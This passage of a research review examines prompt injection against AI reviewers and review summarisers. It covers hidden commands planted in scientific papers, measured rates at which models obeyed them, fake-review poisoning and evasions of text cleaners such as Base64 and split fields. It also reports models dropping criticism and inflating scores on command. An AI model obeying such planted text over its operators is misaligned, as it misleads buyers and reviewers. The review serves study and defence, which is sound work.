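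People already use attacks of this kind outside the laboratory. Luo and Chen describe a Chinese television investigation from March 2026 into businesses that post fake reviews online to get invented brands into AI recommendations, sometimes within hours. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that adding as few as 13 promotional words to one page got an invented name into 38% to 51% of AI-written research reports when the search returned the altered text. After an early version of the paper appeared, several online communities reported that people had posted content there to influence AI answers, and the communities changed their moderation.

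Even a definition that covered false claims would miss the method in *C3H* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026). It raised a product's exposure in small recommendation models by deleting and reordering words in the product's description and adjusting its photograph, without adding any text.

The argument for defining "prompt injection" narrowly begins with the purpose of reviews, which is to persuade. A model that never let a claim change its choice would be useless. A report of a safety hazard belongs in a review unless it is false, but an instruction to a moderation model never does. A platform can therefore remove instructions by looking at the text alone, but it needs outside evidence to judge claims, such as proof of purchase or links between accounts. If "prompt injection" covered every false claim that influences a model, it would include nearly all fake reviews and would no longer describe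 a distinct problem with its own remedy.

A single instruction can also tell a model to leave out every complaint, whatever it is about, while a false claim has to answer each complaint or discredit the people who made them. In some tasks instructions also work better than false claims. When Tang and colleagues had models choose between job applicants, an instruction cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.5 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 25, compared with 8.5 and 5.5 for a false recommendation from an authority. Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost more accuracy to the instruction than to the false recommendation, but Gemini 3 Pro did not. These figures are rough, since Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy before any manipulation ranged from 56.5% to 91.0% across the job applicant tests.

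The narrow name is still useful for one mechanism, but a platform should not use it to decide what to test. Comparing a model's decisions with and without the planted text catches instructions, invented hazards and false endorsements. The platform would then need to find out which one changed the decision, because the remedies differ.

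## Experiments on scientific peer review

The most direct measurements of whether planted text can suppress criticism come from scientific peer review. Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other scientists read it, list its strengths and weaknesses, and recommend whether to publish it. Some of them now use a chatbot to do this, often against the rules. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that AI helped with at least 15.8% of the reviews for one large AI conference in 2024. An author who expects this can hide an instruction in the paper, which may make the model praise the paper instead of looking for faults.

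Researchers can measure the effect of planted text because two large AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, publish the reviews and scores that people gave to submissions. Researchers can have a model review the same papers with and without the planted text, then compare both results with the human reviews and scores. Outsiders have no comparable record from review platforms.

### From hidden requests to a retraction

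The idea of putting prompts in papers seems to have spread from social media. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*, Jonathan Lorraine, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, suggested in November 2024 that such prompts could help authors avoid harsh reviews by AI. In July 2025 the news magazine Nikkei Asia reported hidden prompts in preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) by authors at 14 institutions in eight countries.

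Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 papers with hidden prompts. These ranged from one-line demands for a positive review to detailed evaluation guidelines. Superinteressante describes a 186-word prompt hidden in the space after a full stop. It instructed the model to present the paper's strengths as groundbreaking and any weaknesses as minor and easy to fix.

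Lin found no hidden prompts in published papers at that time, but warned that authors could insert them for reviewers and remove them before publication. A case from November 2026 fits this warning. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct in papers, had found an instruction in a figure in a preprint. The instruction was in tiny type in the graph's colour, and the journal version did not contain it.

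In another case, a biomechanics journal published a paper with the prompt still in it. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper on 19 November 2026, after readers found the hidden instructions in its data availability statement. According to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the authors confirmed that they had added the prompt when they revised the manuscript. The retraction notice cites a breach of editorial policy and mentions no effect on the reviews.

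### Traps for careless reviewers

Some authors said their prompts were traps. The Decoder reported that a professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of a paper, while Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI. This defence has some merit because, as a computer science reviewer pointed out in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025), a hidden prompt can help an author only if the reviewer uses a model, which reviewers are not supposed to do.

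Lin rejects the defence that the prompts were traps to catch AI use, because they consistently served the authors' own interests. Search Engine Journal adds that a real trap would tell the model not to review the paper. A glowing review is also poor evidence of AI use, since people write them too. But Lin allows that the authors' motives probably varied, from naive copying to deliberate manipulation.

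In 2026, the organisers of ICML, another large AI conference, tried to catch reviewers who used AI by hiding instructions in the papers they sent out for review. The instructions told any model to include certain telltale phrases in its review. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reported that this caught about 2% of the authors, whom ICML requires to review other people's submissions, and that the conference rejected those authors' papers as a penalty.

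NeurIPS followed in July 2026, and some reviewers objected. In The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy*, Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, argued that such traps presume bad faith and damage the trust peer review relies on. He had found a hidden prompt in the first paper he was reviewing, assumed the authors had planted it, and rejected the paper. He reversed the decision after finding a prompt in a second paper. The organisers say they have told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers. Auer's mistake supports the earlier suspicion that a business would probably be blamed for an instruction a rival planted in its reviews.

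The ICML trap is also rare evidence of hidden instructions working outside the laboratory, since hundreds of reviewers submitted text in which a model had obeyed one. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI without being caught. Adding a stock phrase to a review is a smaller departure from the task than changing its verdict.

### A thousand papers and a leaning towards acceptance

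Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested whether injected instructions can change a review's verdict. He had ten models review 1,000 random submissions to ICLR 2024 using the conference's review form, which includes an overall rating from 1 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept). Each model reviewed each paper three times: once unchanged, once with a short request for high scores and praise, and once with a request for low scores and criticism.

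The table shows the share of ratings that were at least a borderline accept. For the human reviewers, it was 43%. The last column shows how often a model gave a rating that is not on the form, usually a 4.

| Model | No request | Request for praise | Request for criticism | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
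| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

Most models strongly favoured acceptance even without an attack, although the prompt included the fact that ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter of papers. Keuper concludes that authors have little need to cheat. This bias also makes the headline result, acceptance rates of up to 100%, look stronger than it is. The request for praise raised GPT-5 mini's acceptance rate by 46 points but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only six, so it changed few of Gemini's decisions. The request for criticism shows the models' weakness more clearly, since it cut the rates of five models to zero, from 54% for GPT-5 mini and at least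 85% for the other four.

Neither request had much effect on Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek, but this is no sign of good judgement, since they also failed to follow the form's rating scale more than half the time. Keuper suggests that models that follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate, which would be a problem for any platform that wants a model to apply its rules exactly.

Keuper's design probably made the attack easier than it would be in practice. He put the request at the start of the message that contained the paper, where a reviewer's own instructions might appear, so the models could reasonably have treated it as the reviewer's instruction. In a separate test, white or tiny text hidden in a PDF reached ChatGPT, but not Google's Gemini website or software that reads an image of each page.

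Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, found much smaller effects. They hid a request for acceptance in white type on every page of 400 ICLR and NeurIPS papers and tested three older models. The average score rose by about 0.3 points out of 10 for GPT-4o mini and by 0.40 to 0.45 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but did not change measurably for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o mini noticed the request in one paper and gave it a score of 1, much as Claude Opus 4.6 turned against a brand in Paeng's experiment.

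In this study the models mostly scored papers lower than people did, the opposite of Keuper's result. The prompt may explain some of the difference, since it told the models to reject papers that were unsound, badly presented or unoriginal. Language models therefore don't always lean towards praise, although this leaning also appears in AI summaries of customer reviews. In most comparisons, the models' scores didn't clearly separate papers the conferences had accepted from those they had rejected, so the models were poor judges even before the attack.

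### Higher scores and fewer criticisms

A review can lose its criticism even if its score doesn't change. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured both in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, using 12 models and 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. They inserted one explicit command at the top of each paper, demanding a positive review. A modified font made the command look something like a copyright notice to a person, while software extracted the actual command.

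The table covers the papers that a model rated below 8 out of 10 without the command. It shows how many of them got a higher score with the command, and how many got a shorter list of weaknesses.

| Model | Higher score, NeurIPS 2022 | Higher score, ICLR 2025 | Fewer weaknesses, NeurIPS 2022 | Fewer weaknesses, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96.4% | 25.8% | 35.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 74.3% | 49.8% | 41.2% |
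| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.4% | 35.7% | 26.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20.2% | 14.3% | 34.0% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.1% | 8.7% | 34.5% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 7.3% | 29.5% | 34.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 8.8% | 37.5% | 39.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's newer models resisted the command well. The command raised at most 4.9% of GPT-5.4's low-rated papers to a score of 8 or more at any of the three conferences, compared with 63% to 69% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Some of the figures are based on few papers. For example, Gemini 3 Flash initially scored only 13.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8.

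The resistant models still listed fewer weaknesses for about 30% to 40% of the papers. Li and colleagues take this to mean that planted text can soften a review without raising its score. If so, review platforms that check only ratings would miss the change. But a model that reviews the same paper twice may well list six weaknesses the first time and five the second. Li and colleagues do not report how often the number fell between two reviews of an untouched paper, or how often it rose with the command.

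The paper's own test of different wordings suggests that much of the drop in weaknesses listed is ordinary variation. The most effective wording, which demanded the top score, raised Gemini 3 Flash's score for every low-rated paper but reduced the number of weaknesses in only 27.8% of cases, a lower rate than for GPT-5.4, which largely did not follow its command. The 49.8% rate for Gemini 3 Flash on NeurIPS papers is more likely to include a real effect.

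Counting weaknesses also doesn't show which ones disappeared. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, a study of medical peer review, avoided this problem by planting flaws. It used four versions of one urology paper, one sound and the others with a flaw in the methods, the results or the discussion. Three older models reviewed each version 30 times under each condition. According to a 2025 preprint of the study, hidden text pushed acceptance to nearly 100% and made the models significantly worse at finding the flaws. This is the most direct evidence that hidden text can suppress justified criticism, though the study tested versions of only one paper.

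### Wording, position and the model behind the chatbot

GPT-5 mini resisted Li and colleagues' command but followed Keuper's request every time. The two studies used different thresholds and put the text in different places, but the wording may also matter. Keuper's text was an ordinary opinion with a request attached. In their main test, Li and colleagues told the model to disregard its instructions, a phrase developers have had years to train models against.

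Li and colleagues compared several wordings on fewer than 100 papers from ICLR 2023, using Gemini 3 Flash. Asking for the top score raised the score of every paper, while forbidding any mention of weaknesses raised it for only 36.7%. The ban also did not clearly suppress mentions of weaknesses, whose number fell for 36.7% of papers, compared with 28% to 35% for the other wordings. Repeating a command up to nine times made it no more effective.

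The command's position made a large difference. Scores rose for 91.1% of papers with the command at the end, 73.4% with it at the top, and 58.2% with it in the middle, which was also a poor position in the planted travel reviews. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, found instead that instructions near the beginning had the most influence, so the best position seems to depend on the model and on how the software passes the document to it.

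Torrielli and colleagues tested finished chatbot products, using them as a hurried reviewer would. In 5,600 trials, ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Search Engine Journal reported on a larger version of the study, published in July 2026, with 100 papers and 42,000 outputs. Instructions to write a positive review worked more than 98% of the time on both chatbots.

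The larger version also tested traps. Instructions to refuse the review and to send the reviewer to a web address that alerts the organisers each worked more than 98% of the time. An instruction to mark the review with Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones worked in 94.27% of cases on ChatGPT and 88.17% on Gemini. Traps and attacks both use hidden instructions, so neither would work on a chatbot that ignored all such instructions.

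The risk depends heavily on which chatbot a reviewer uses. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, which also simulated medical peer review, hidden text changed the recommendation in 84.4% of 720 trials. The rate was 100% for DeepSeek, 97.8% for Gemini, 82.8% for ChatGPT and 57.2% for Claude. Warning the models that a manuscript might contain such text lowered Claude's rate to 38.9% and Gemini's to 85.6%, but barely changed the rates for the other two.

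### Better scores without a command

Authors can also influence a model without giving it any instruction. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) used software to rewrite only the abstracts of papers, leaving the scientific content unchanged. The strongest version of the attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original AI review had recommended rejection. It raised ratings by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 for GPT-5.4 mini. It took about five minutes and cost a dollar per paper.

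GPT-5.4 mini was among the models that resisted Li and colleagues' command, which raised none of its low-rated papers to a score of 8. Resisting commands evidently doesn't stop a model from giving smoother prose higher scores. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of this research, describes a similar study in which rewording whole papers raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points. A filter for instructions wouldn't catch this rewording, which is hard to distinguish from the editing that every careful author does. A broker could polish fake customer reviews in the same way until a model rated them more credible, though nobody appears to have tested this.

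### How far the comparison with customer reviews holds

Peer review is closest to a fake review containing an instruction to approve it. In both, one person writes the whole text and one model judges it. But a model reviewing a paper has to find the faults itself, while the criticism a business wants to hide is already stated in other customers' reviews. An injected instruction that stops a model from noticing a statistical error might not make it overlook ten guests who report food poisoning. Only the experiment with planted flaws comes close to testing this, and those flaws took some expertise to see.

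A summary of customer reviews also draws on many writers, whereas a paper's author controls almost everything the model reads. A planted review is read alongside all the genuine ones, which gives a platform some protection, but four planted reviews among 120 were enough to mislead the models in Zendel and colleagues' test.

A command is easier to hide in a scientific paper than in a customer review. A PDF has dozens of pages, margins, figures and custom fonts that can conceal text, while a plain-text review form has none of these. Keuper's request would still work in a review form as a visible sentence, because customers normally write things like "this is really good", and only the part about scores would look odd.

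A moderation model typically returns a fixed label, not an essay. Fixed output did not protect the models in Keuper's experiment, which had to choose a rating from a list and still followed the planted request. But it does limit the impact of small effects. An increase of 0.3 points, like the one Bonifazi and colleagues found for GPT-4o mini, would change a yes-or-no decision only in borderline cases, whereas it might make the tone of a written summary slightly kinder.

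The operator's instructions also matter. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, distinguish between reviewers who privately use a chatbot and official AI systems run by a conference. Most of these experiments imitate the first group, with a general-purpose model and a simple prompt, but a review platform is more like the second. Keuper notes that his results may not apply to models trained specifically for reviewing. When Bonifazi and colleagues told the models to recommend rejection, the hidden request for acceptance raised GPT-4o mini's scores by half a point at most and had no clear effect on the two Gemini models. A platform that gives its model firm, specific rules may therefore be harder to manipulate than a reviewer who just asks for an opinion.

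Researchers who hide instructions in their papers also have more to lose than brokers who post fake reviews. They sign their work, and ICLR now treats hidden instructions to models as research misconduct. A broker using disposable accounts risks little more than losing them, and can try again the next day with different wording.

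## Effects on buyers, sellers and trust in platforms

Nobody appears to have measured how much buyers or sellers lose when injected instructions suppress reviews. Measuring this directly would require a record of which moderation decisions an attacker had influenced, and no platform has published one. But researchers have measured how fake reviews affect a product's ranking and how buyers react when a summary misrepresents the reviews. These findings give a rough idea of what a successful attack could do.

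### Fake reviews and app rankings

In *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) studied the 40,570 apps that reached the top 1,500 of China's App Store at least once between November 2018 and October 2019. Apple filtered out about 10% of the apps' 58 million reviews, and the researchers classified 86% of the filtered reviews, about five million, as manipulated. They then examined how an app's rank, their measure of sales, changed after manipulated reviews appeared.

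Doubling the number of fake five-star reviews was associated with an 11.1% improvement in an app's rank within a week, or 82 places. Doubling fake one-star reviews was also associated with a 9.2% improvement, or 68 places. Gu and colleagues suggest that readers recognise many fake complaints and ignore them, while the extra reviews still make the app more visible. This explanation fits their text analysis, in which fake praise closely resembled genuine praise but fake complaints differed more from genuine ones.

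After about a month the effect turned negative, as Apple gradually found and removed the reviews. The distortion could take six months to clear. A seller therefore gains most in the first weeks. An instruction that got a fake review past a moderation model would still benefit the seller even if staff found the review a month later.

If the result for one-star reviews means that the number of reviews helps an app rise, a business that has honest complaints removed loses some of that help. It might do better to leave the complaints in place and have a summary omit them. This is an inference, because honest complaints also put buyers off, and Gu and colleagues' headline figures cover only manipulated reviews.

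The study is also limited to one country's store before language models were common, and it can count only the fakes that Apple caught, so it misses the most convincing ones. Developers who buy reviews may also advertise more in the same week, which would make the reviews look more effective than they were. The effects were weaker for paid apps, apps other than games and apps from large developers. Hotels and restaurants also cost money, so their buyers may be harder to fool.

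### Summaries that soften reviews without an attack

Any harm from a steered summary adds to the errors that summaries already contain. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared Tripadvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels in 21 American cities with 96,630 reviews from the preceding twelve months. It scored the tone of both with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, and was as much as 0.45 for weak hotels, compared with about 0.2 for good ones.

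Some of this gap probably comes from the method. VADER adds up the positive and negative words in a text and compresses the total into its scale, so a paragraph with mostly positive words scores close to 1. Suppose 85 of a hotel's 100 reviews score 0.95 each and the other 15 score −0.70. The reviews average 0.70, but a summary paragraph that covered the complaints in proportion could still score above 0.9. The same effect could widen the gap for hotels with mixed reviews. Quan and Shen list the study's limitations as its reliance on VADER, a single platform and a single point in time. They did not compare the summaries with ones written by people.

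In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego had language models summarise product reviews and news interviews, one at a time. Another model then labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summaries changed the sentiment of the original in about 26% of cases, which is the figure cited earlier.

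An earlier version of the paper gives a more mixed picture than this figure, which is often taken to mean that summaries flatter products. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the changes for 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics by direction, and the table adds them up.

| Model | Summary more positive than the review | Summary more negative than the review | Neutral or negative review turned positive |
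|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 3.8% |

Three of the models made reviews more positive about as often as more negative, while Phi-3-mini mostly made them more negative, usually by turning praise neutral. Most Amazon reviews are positive, so there was more praise to tone down than criticism. The table therefore doesn't show how likely a given complaint was to stay negative.

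The reviews in the sample were also unusually long. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that they had picked the 1,000 longest, which averaged 2,180 tokens. The labelling model agreed with customers' star ratings 92% of the time, so some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors. One peer reviewer objected that, without human summaries for comparison, nobody could tell whether the models did worse than people would. Alessa and colleagues accepted this but argued that platforms summarise far too many reviews for people to do the work.

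### How buyers react to a wrong summary

Alessa and colleagues then tested whether such changes affect what people buy. They recruited 70 people online and showed them either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Participants chose the product 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% of the time after reading the original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary. The paper describes people as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which means they were about 60% more likely to buy.

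UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, which it calls examples of extreme changes. The earlier version of the paper reported such flips in about 4% of Amazon reviews. If no other change affected buyers, the ordinary bias of the summarizing models would raise purchases by a little over one percentage point on average.

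The selection is less of a problem when estimating what an attack could do, because an attacker would want to turn criticism into praise. But the test still differs from a real platform, since each summary covered one review and the participants spent no money. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* also reports that they chose between two makers of the same kind of product. Chance would give 50%, close to the 52% observed, so the result may show how much a flattering summary shifts a choice between two products, not how many people would buy at all.

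*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which people saw both a summary and the reviews. The researchers took Amazon's own summaries of a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, and reversed the judgments by hand to create positive and negative versions. After reading a product's description, 278 Americans saw a summary and four customer reviews, with either the summary or the reviews first. At each step they rated the product on a five-point scale, imagining that a friend had asked them to buy it.

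The table shows how far a summary moved the average participant's opinion, calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

| When people saw the summary | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | up 0.3 points | down 1.5 points |
| After the reviews | up 0.2 points | down 0.6 points |

Negative summaries had much more effect than positive ones, probably in part because the product descriptions had already made a good impression, leaving little room for improvement. An attacker who replaced a warning with praise would therefore gain mainly by removing the warning. When the summary came first, as it does on Amazon's pages, people who saw the positive and negative versions differed by about 1.8 points.

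Reading the reviews limited the harm. When the reviews and the summary conflicted, participants' ratings moved further towards the reviews. Only 22.5% of ratings stayed the same after people read contradictory reviews, compared with 46.2% after a contradictory summary. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful, though Wang and colleagues found that they often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

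This correction depends on people reading the reviews and on the negative ones still being there. The experiment guaranteed both, but on a real page many people stop at the summary. If a moderation model has removed the complaints, reading further doesn't help. Removing complaints may therefore do more harm than leaving them out of the summary to careful buyers, who would otherwise have caught the error.

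### Why fake reviews count for more in summaries

Fake reviews can distort a summary without containing any instructions. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, attribute this to how Amazon builds its summaries. By their account, older machine-learning models first find the themes that reviews mention most often, such as battery life. Other models judge whether each mention is positive or negative, ignoring reviews that mention none of the themes. A small language model then writes a paragraph from the themes and their scores.

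Paid reviewers tend to praise the same general merits, while genuine customers describe particular experiences. In an archive of Amazon reviews, probable fakes were longer than other reviews (61 words against 45) and more similar to one another. When Zhai and Ching grouped the reviews by theme, 50.4% of the fakes fell into a group, compared with 41.7% of the others. At these rates, if 20 of a product's 100 reviews were fake, about 23% of the reviews behind the summary would be fake, modestly more than their 20% share of all reviews.

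To test this on Amazon's live summaries, Zhai and Ching collected data on 16,921 products in September 2025. They could not observe which reviews were fake, so they compared kinds of product. The clean group was goods sold by Amazon itself, which earlier research found hardly ever buys reviews. The suspect group was products with low credibility grades from RateBud, a commercial website. Among products with similar ratings on the same page of search results, summaries were about 0.1 points more positive on a five-point scale for suspect products and about 0.07 points more negative for goods sold by Amazon.

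After Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, the sales ranks of suspect products improved by about 20% relative to others, while those of Amazon's own goods worsened by about 10%. Trends had not clearly differed before then. Zhai and Ching also checked expensive products, where fake reviews cost more because sellers usually refund the purchase. Above $100, the difference in tone between Amazon's goods and everyone else's disappeared, as their explanation predicts.

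The suspect group is the weak point because about 70% of its products had a C from RateBud, a grade the site describes as "good". A stricter definition gave largely similar results, though. The grades also date from 2025, while the sales figures end in 2024. A 0.1-point change in tone seems small for a 20% change in rank, so something else may have helped third-party sellers at the same time.

If Zhai and Ching describe Amazon's process correctly, it also makes prompt injection harder. The language model that writes the summary receives themes and scores, so an instruction in a planted review has no obvious way to reach it. A seller who wants a better summary would probably do better to buy many reviews that praise the same feature.

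### How trust could fail

Buyers protect themselves partly by comparing reviews. When Murphy (2026), in *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026*, asked what matters most in a review, the most common answer was that other reviews say something similar (56%). Suppression undermines this check. If nine of ten reports of food poisoning disappear, a careful reader who can't see that the others existed has good reason to discount the tenth as one guest's bad luck.

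Customers may notice when their negative reviews are removed. A customer whose honest review disappears without a convincing explanation has less reason to write another, and if such customers stop posting, the platform loses criticism that makes its positive reviews informative. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for removals caused by injected instructions, but there is some evidence that negative reviews can decline even when none are removed. *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examined new reviews after a platform introduced AI summaries. The summaries seemed to replace some reviews, mainly strongly negative ones, and particularly at lower-status hotels. Inexperienced reviewers also began to imitate the summaries. The study compared matched hotels on Tripadvisor and Expedia, so a change that affected only one of the two sites at that time could have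 distorted the result.

Fewer negative reviews would in turn mean less criticism in the next summary. An attacker who got a few complaints left out might keep benefiting after the attack ended, though this is speculation.

Suppressing negative reviews would also hurt honest sellers. In Quan and Shen's data, summaries improved the image of weak hotels more than that of good ones, which made the two look more alike. They connect this to the economist George Akerlof's "lemons problem". When buyers can't tell good products from bad, they pay only what an average one is worth, so sellers of good products earn too little and some leave the market. Suppression would have the same effect and would favour sellers willing to cheat. For example, a hotel that paid to fix its kitchen would look no better than one that had its food-poisoning reports hidden.

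Platforms have mixed incentives to prevent this. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, followed 3,781 Amazon products from February 2023 to February 2024 and found that AI summaries increased purchases. The increase was greater for products that buyers can judge from a description than for products they have to try. Zhai and Ching cite another study in which summaries raised purchase rates and led people to read fewer reviews and look at more listings. Platforms therefore earn more from summaries immediately, while the returns and lost trust caused by misleading summaries come later.

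### What people say about reviews and AI summaries

Recent surveys suggest that people still trust reviews and are wary of AI, but most come from companies with a commercial interest. Murphy's survey is from BrightLocal, which sells marketing software to local businesses. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported on a January survey of more than 1,000 Americans conducted for Omnisend, a marketing platform. The others in the table are from Bizrate Insights (2026), which surveys online shoppers; the 2026 retail report by the survey software company Alchemer; and the research firm Gartner (2025). Gartner asked 377 Americans about AI search and summaries in general.

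| Survey | Reviews | AI summaries and recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy | 97% read them; 49% trust them as much as personal recommendations | 82% read AI summaries of reviews; 23% would decide on those alone |
| Digital Commerce 360 | 84% trust them; 33% trust them more than two years ago | 86% have concerns about AI recommendations |
| Bizrate Insights | 71% trust them | 15% trust AI summaries of reviews |
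| Alchemer | 42% worry that they are fake or written by AI | 15.4% name AI recommendations as their most trusted source |
| Gartner | Not asked | 53% distrust or lack confidence in AI search and summaries |

These surveys used different questions and samples, so their percentages can't be compared precisely, but they show that many people read AI summaries they say they don't trust. Their distrust may protect them less than it seems to, since participants in Wang and colleagues' study underestimated how much summaries influenced their own ratings.

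High trust in reviews is also only weak evidence that suppression is rare, because readers can't notice a review they were never shown. If suppression became common, the 84% figure might not change for some time. It would probably fall only after a scandal, and trust in honest platforms and businesses would then fall too.

### Whether ordinary fake reviews do more damage

One objection is that buyers already allow for some dishonesty. According to MediaPost, 93% of people in the Omnisend survey double-check AI recommendations before buying. Gu and colleagues' findings partly support this objection, because manipulated reviews had less effect where buyers had more at stake.

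But buyers rarely know which business is cheating, so they can usually only discount ratings in general. Suppose two hotels both show 4.5 stars, and one of them would have 4.0 if its complaints had stayed up. A sceptical reader who takes a quarter of a star off every rating undervalues the honest hotel by 0.25 and still overvalues the other by 0.25. General scepticism therefore penalises honest businesses and still leaves the cheat with an advantage.

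On present evidence, ordinary fake reviews almost certainly do more damage than injected instructions because they are far more common. Gu and colleagues counted about five million in a year for one store's leading apps. Even the high estimate of injected instructions on Trustpilot, which is based on résumés, was less than 1% of the reviews that the company removed. Ordinary fakes also work on platforms that don't use language models, and posting them requires no knowledge of how a platform's models behave.

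Planted instructions could still do more damage per review than ordinary fakes. In the earlier example of a product with 200 reviews, 60 of them negative, a seller would need 400 fake five-star reviews to cut the negative share to 10%. The seller would typically have to give away a free product for each one, and all 60 complaints would stay visible. One planted instruction could remove every complaint from the summary if the model processed all the reviews together and followed the instruction. Both conditions may be rare on the large platforms, and Amazon's model, as Zhai and Ching describe the process, does not process all the reviews together.

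The two methods can also be combined. A broker could put an injected instruction in fake reviews so that more of them pass screening or stay up longer, and Gu and colleagues found that the gain in rank came in the first weeks.

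## Defences and what tests of them show

A platform can defend against an injected instruction before the model reads it, while the model reads it, or after the model answers. Researchers have tested most of these defences on web pages, scientific papers and AI agents, but hardly any on customer reviews.

### Cleaning the text

Software can first remove anything a human reader couldn't see. It can delete hidden elements from a web page's code. In plain text, it can delete invisible characters and replace look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one.

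Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested both kinds of cleaning on 6,200 imitation social-media pages, with instructions hidden in five kinds of place. Language models answered questions from these pages and were told to ignore any instructions in them. The table shows how often they obeyed anyway. The last column gives the results when the software did both kinds of cleaning and the models also had to cite a passage for every sentence.

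| Hiding place | No cleaning | Page code cleaned | Characters cleaned | Both, with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden parts of the page | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Descriptions of images | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

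Cleaning page code and cleaning characters each worked only on their own hiding places, and neither did much against instructions hidden in labels for screen readers. A plain review form allows only the last of the five hiding places. Cleaning characters added only about 5 milliseconds to answers that took about a second, while cleaning page code added 31. With both in use, the share of questions the models answered fell by about two percentage points.

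Cleaning doesn't remove instructions written in ordinary visible text. Of the attacks that still worked after all the defences, 49% were visible commands of this kind. Attackers can also disguise a command in ways that a cleaner doesn't look for. The scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) caught invisible and look-alike characters but missed commands in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. It caught only some commands split across several fields, which could matter on platforms with separate boxes for a review's title, good points and bad points.

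Some invisible characters have legitimate uses. One joins simple emoji into combined ones, and another is needed for Persian spelling. A platform can avoid damaging reviews that use them by removing invisible characters only from the copy that the model reads and publishing the original.

An assistant that reads web pages needs a cleaner that catches more kinds of hidden text. Khodayari and colleagues recorded 281 injections in elements that the page's code told browsers not to display, and 851 in elements at most one pixel wide or high. A cleaner that looked only for the "do not display" setting would miss the larger group. The cleaner should also keep the rest of the page's structure, because in the team's summarising trials, models followed injected instructions most often when they received the page as plain text.

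### Screening with a detector

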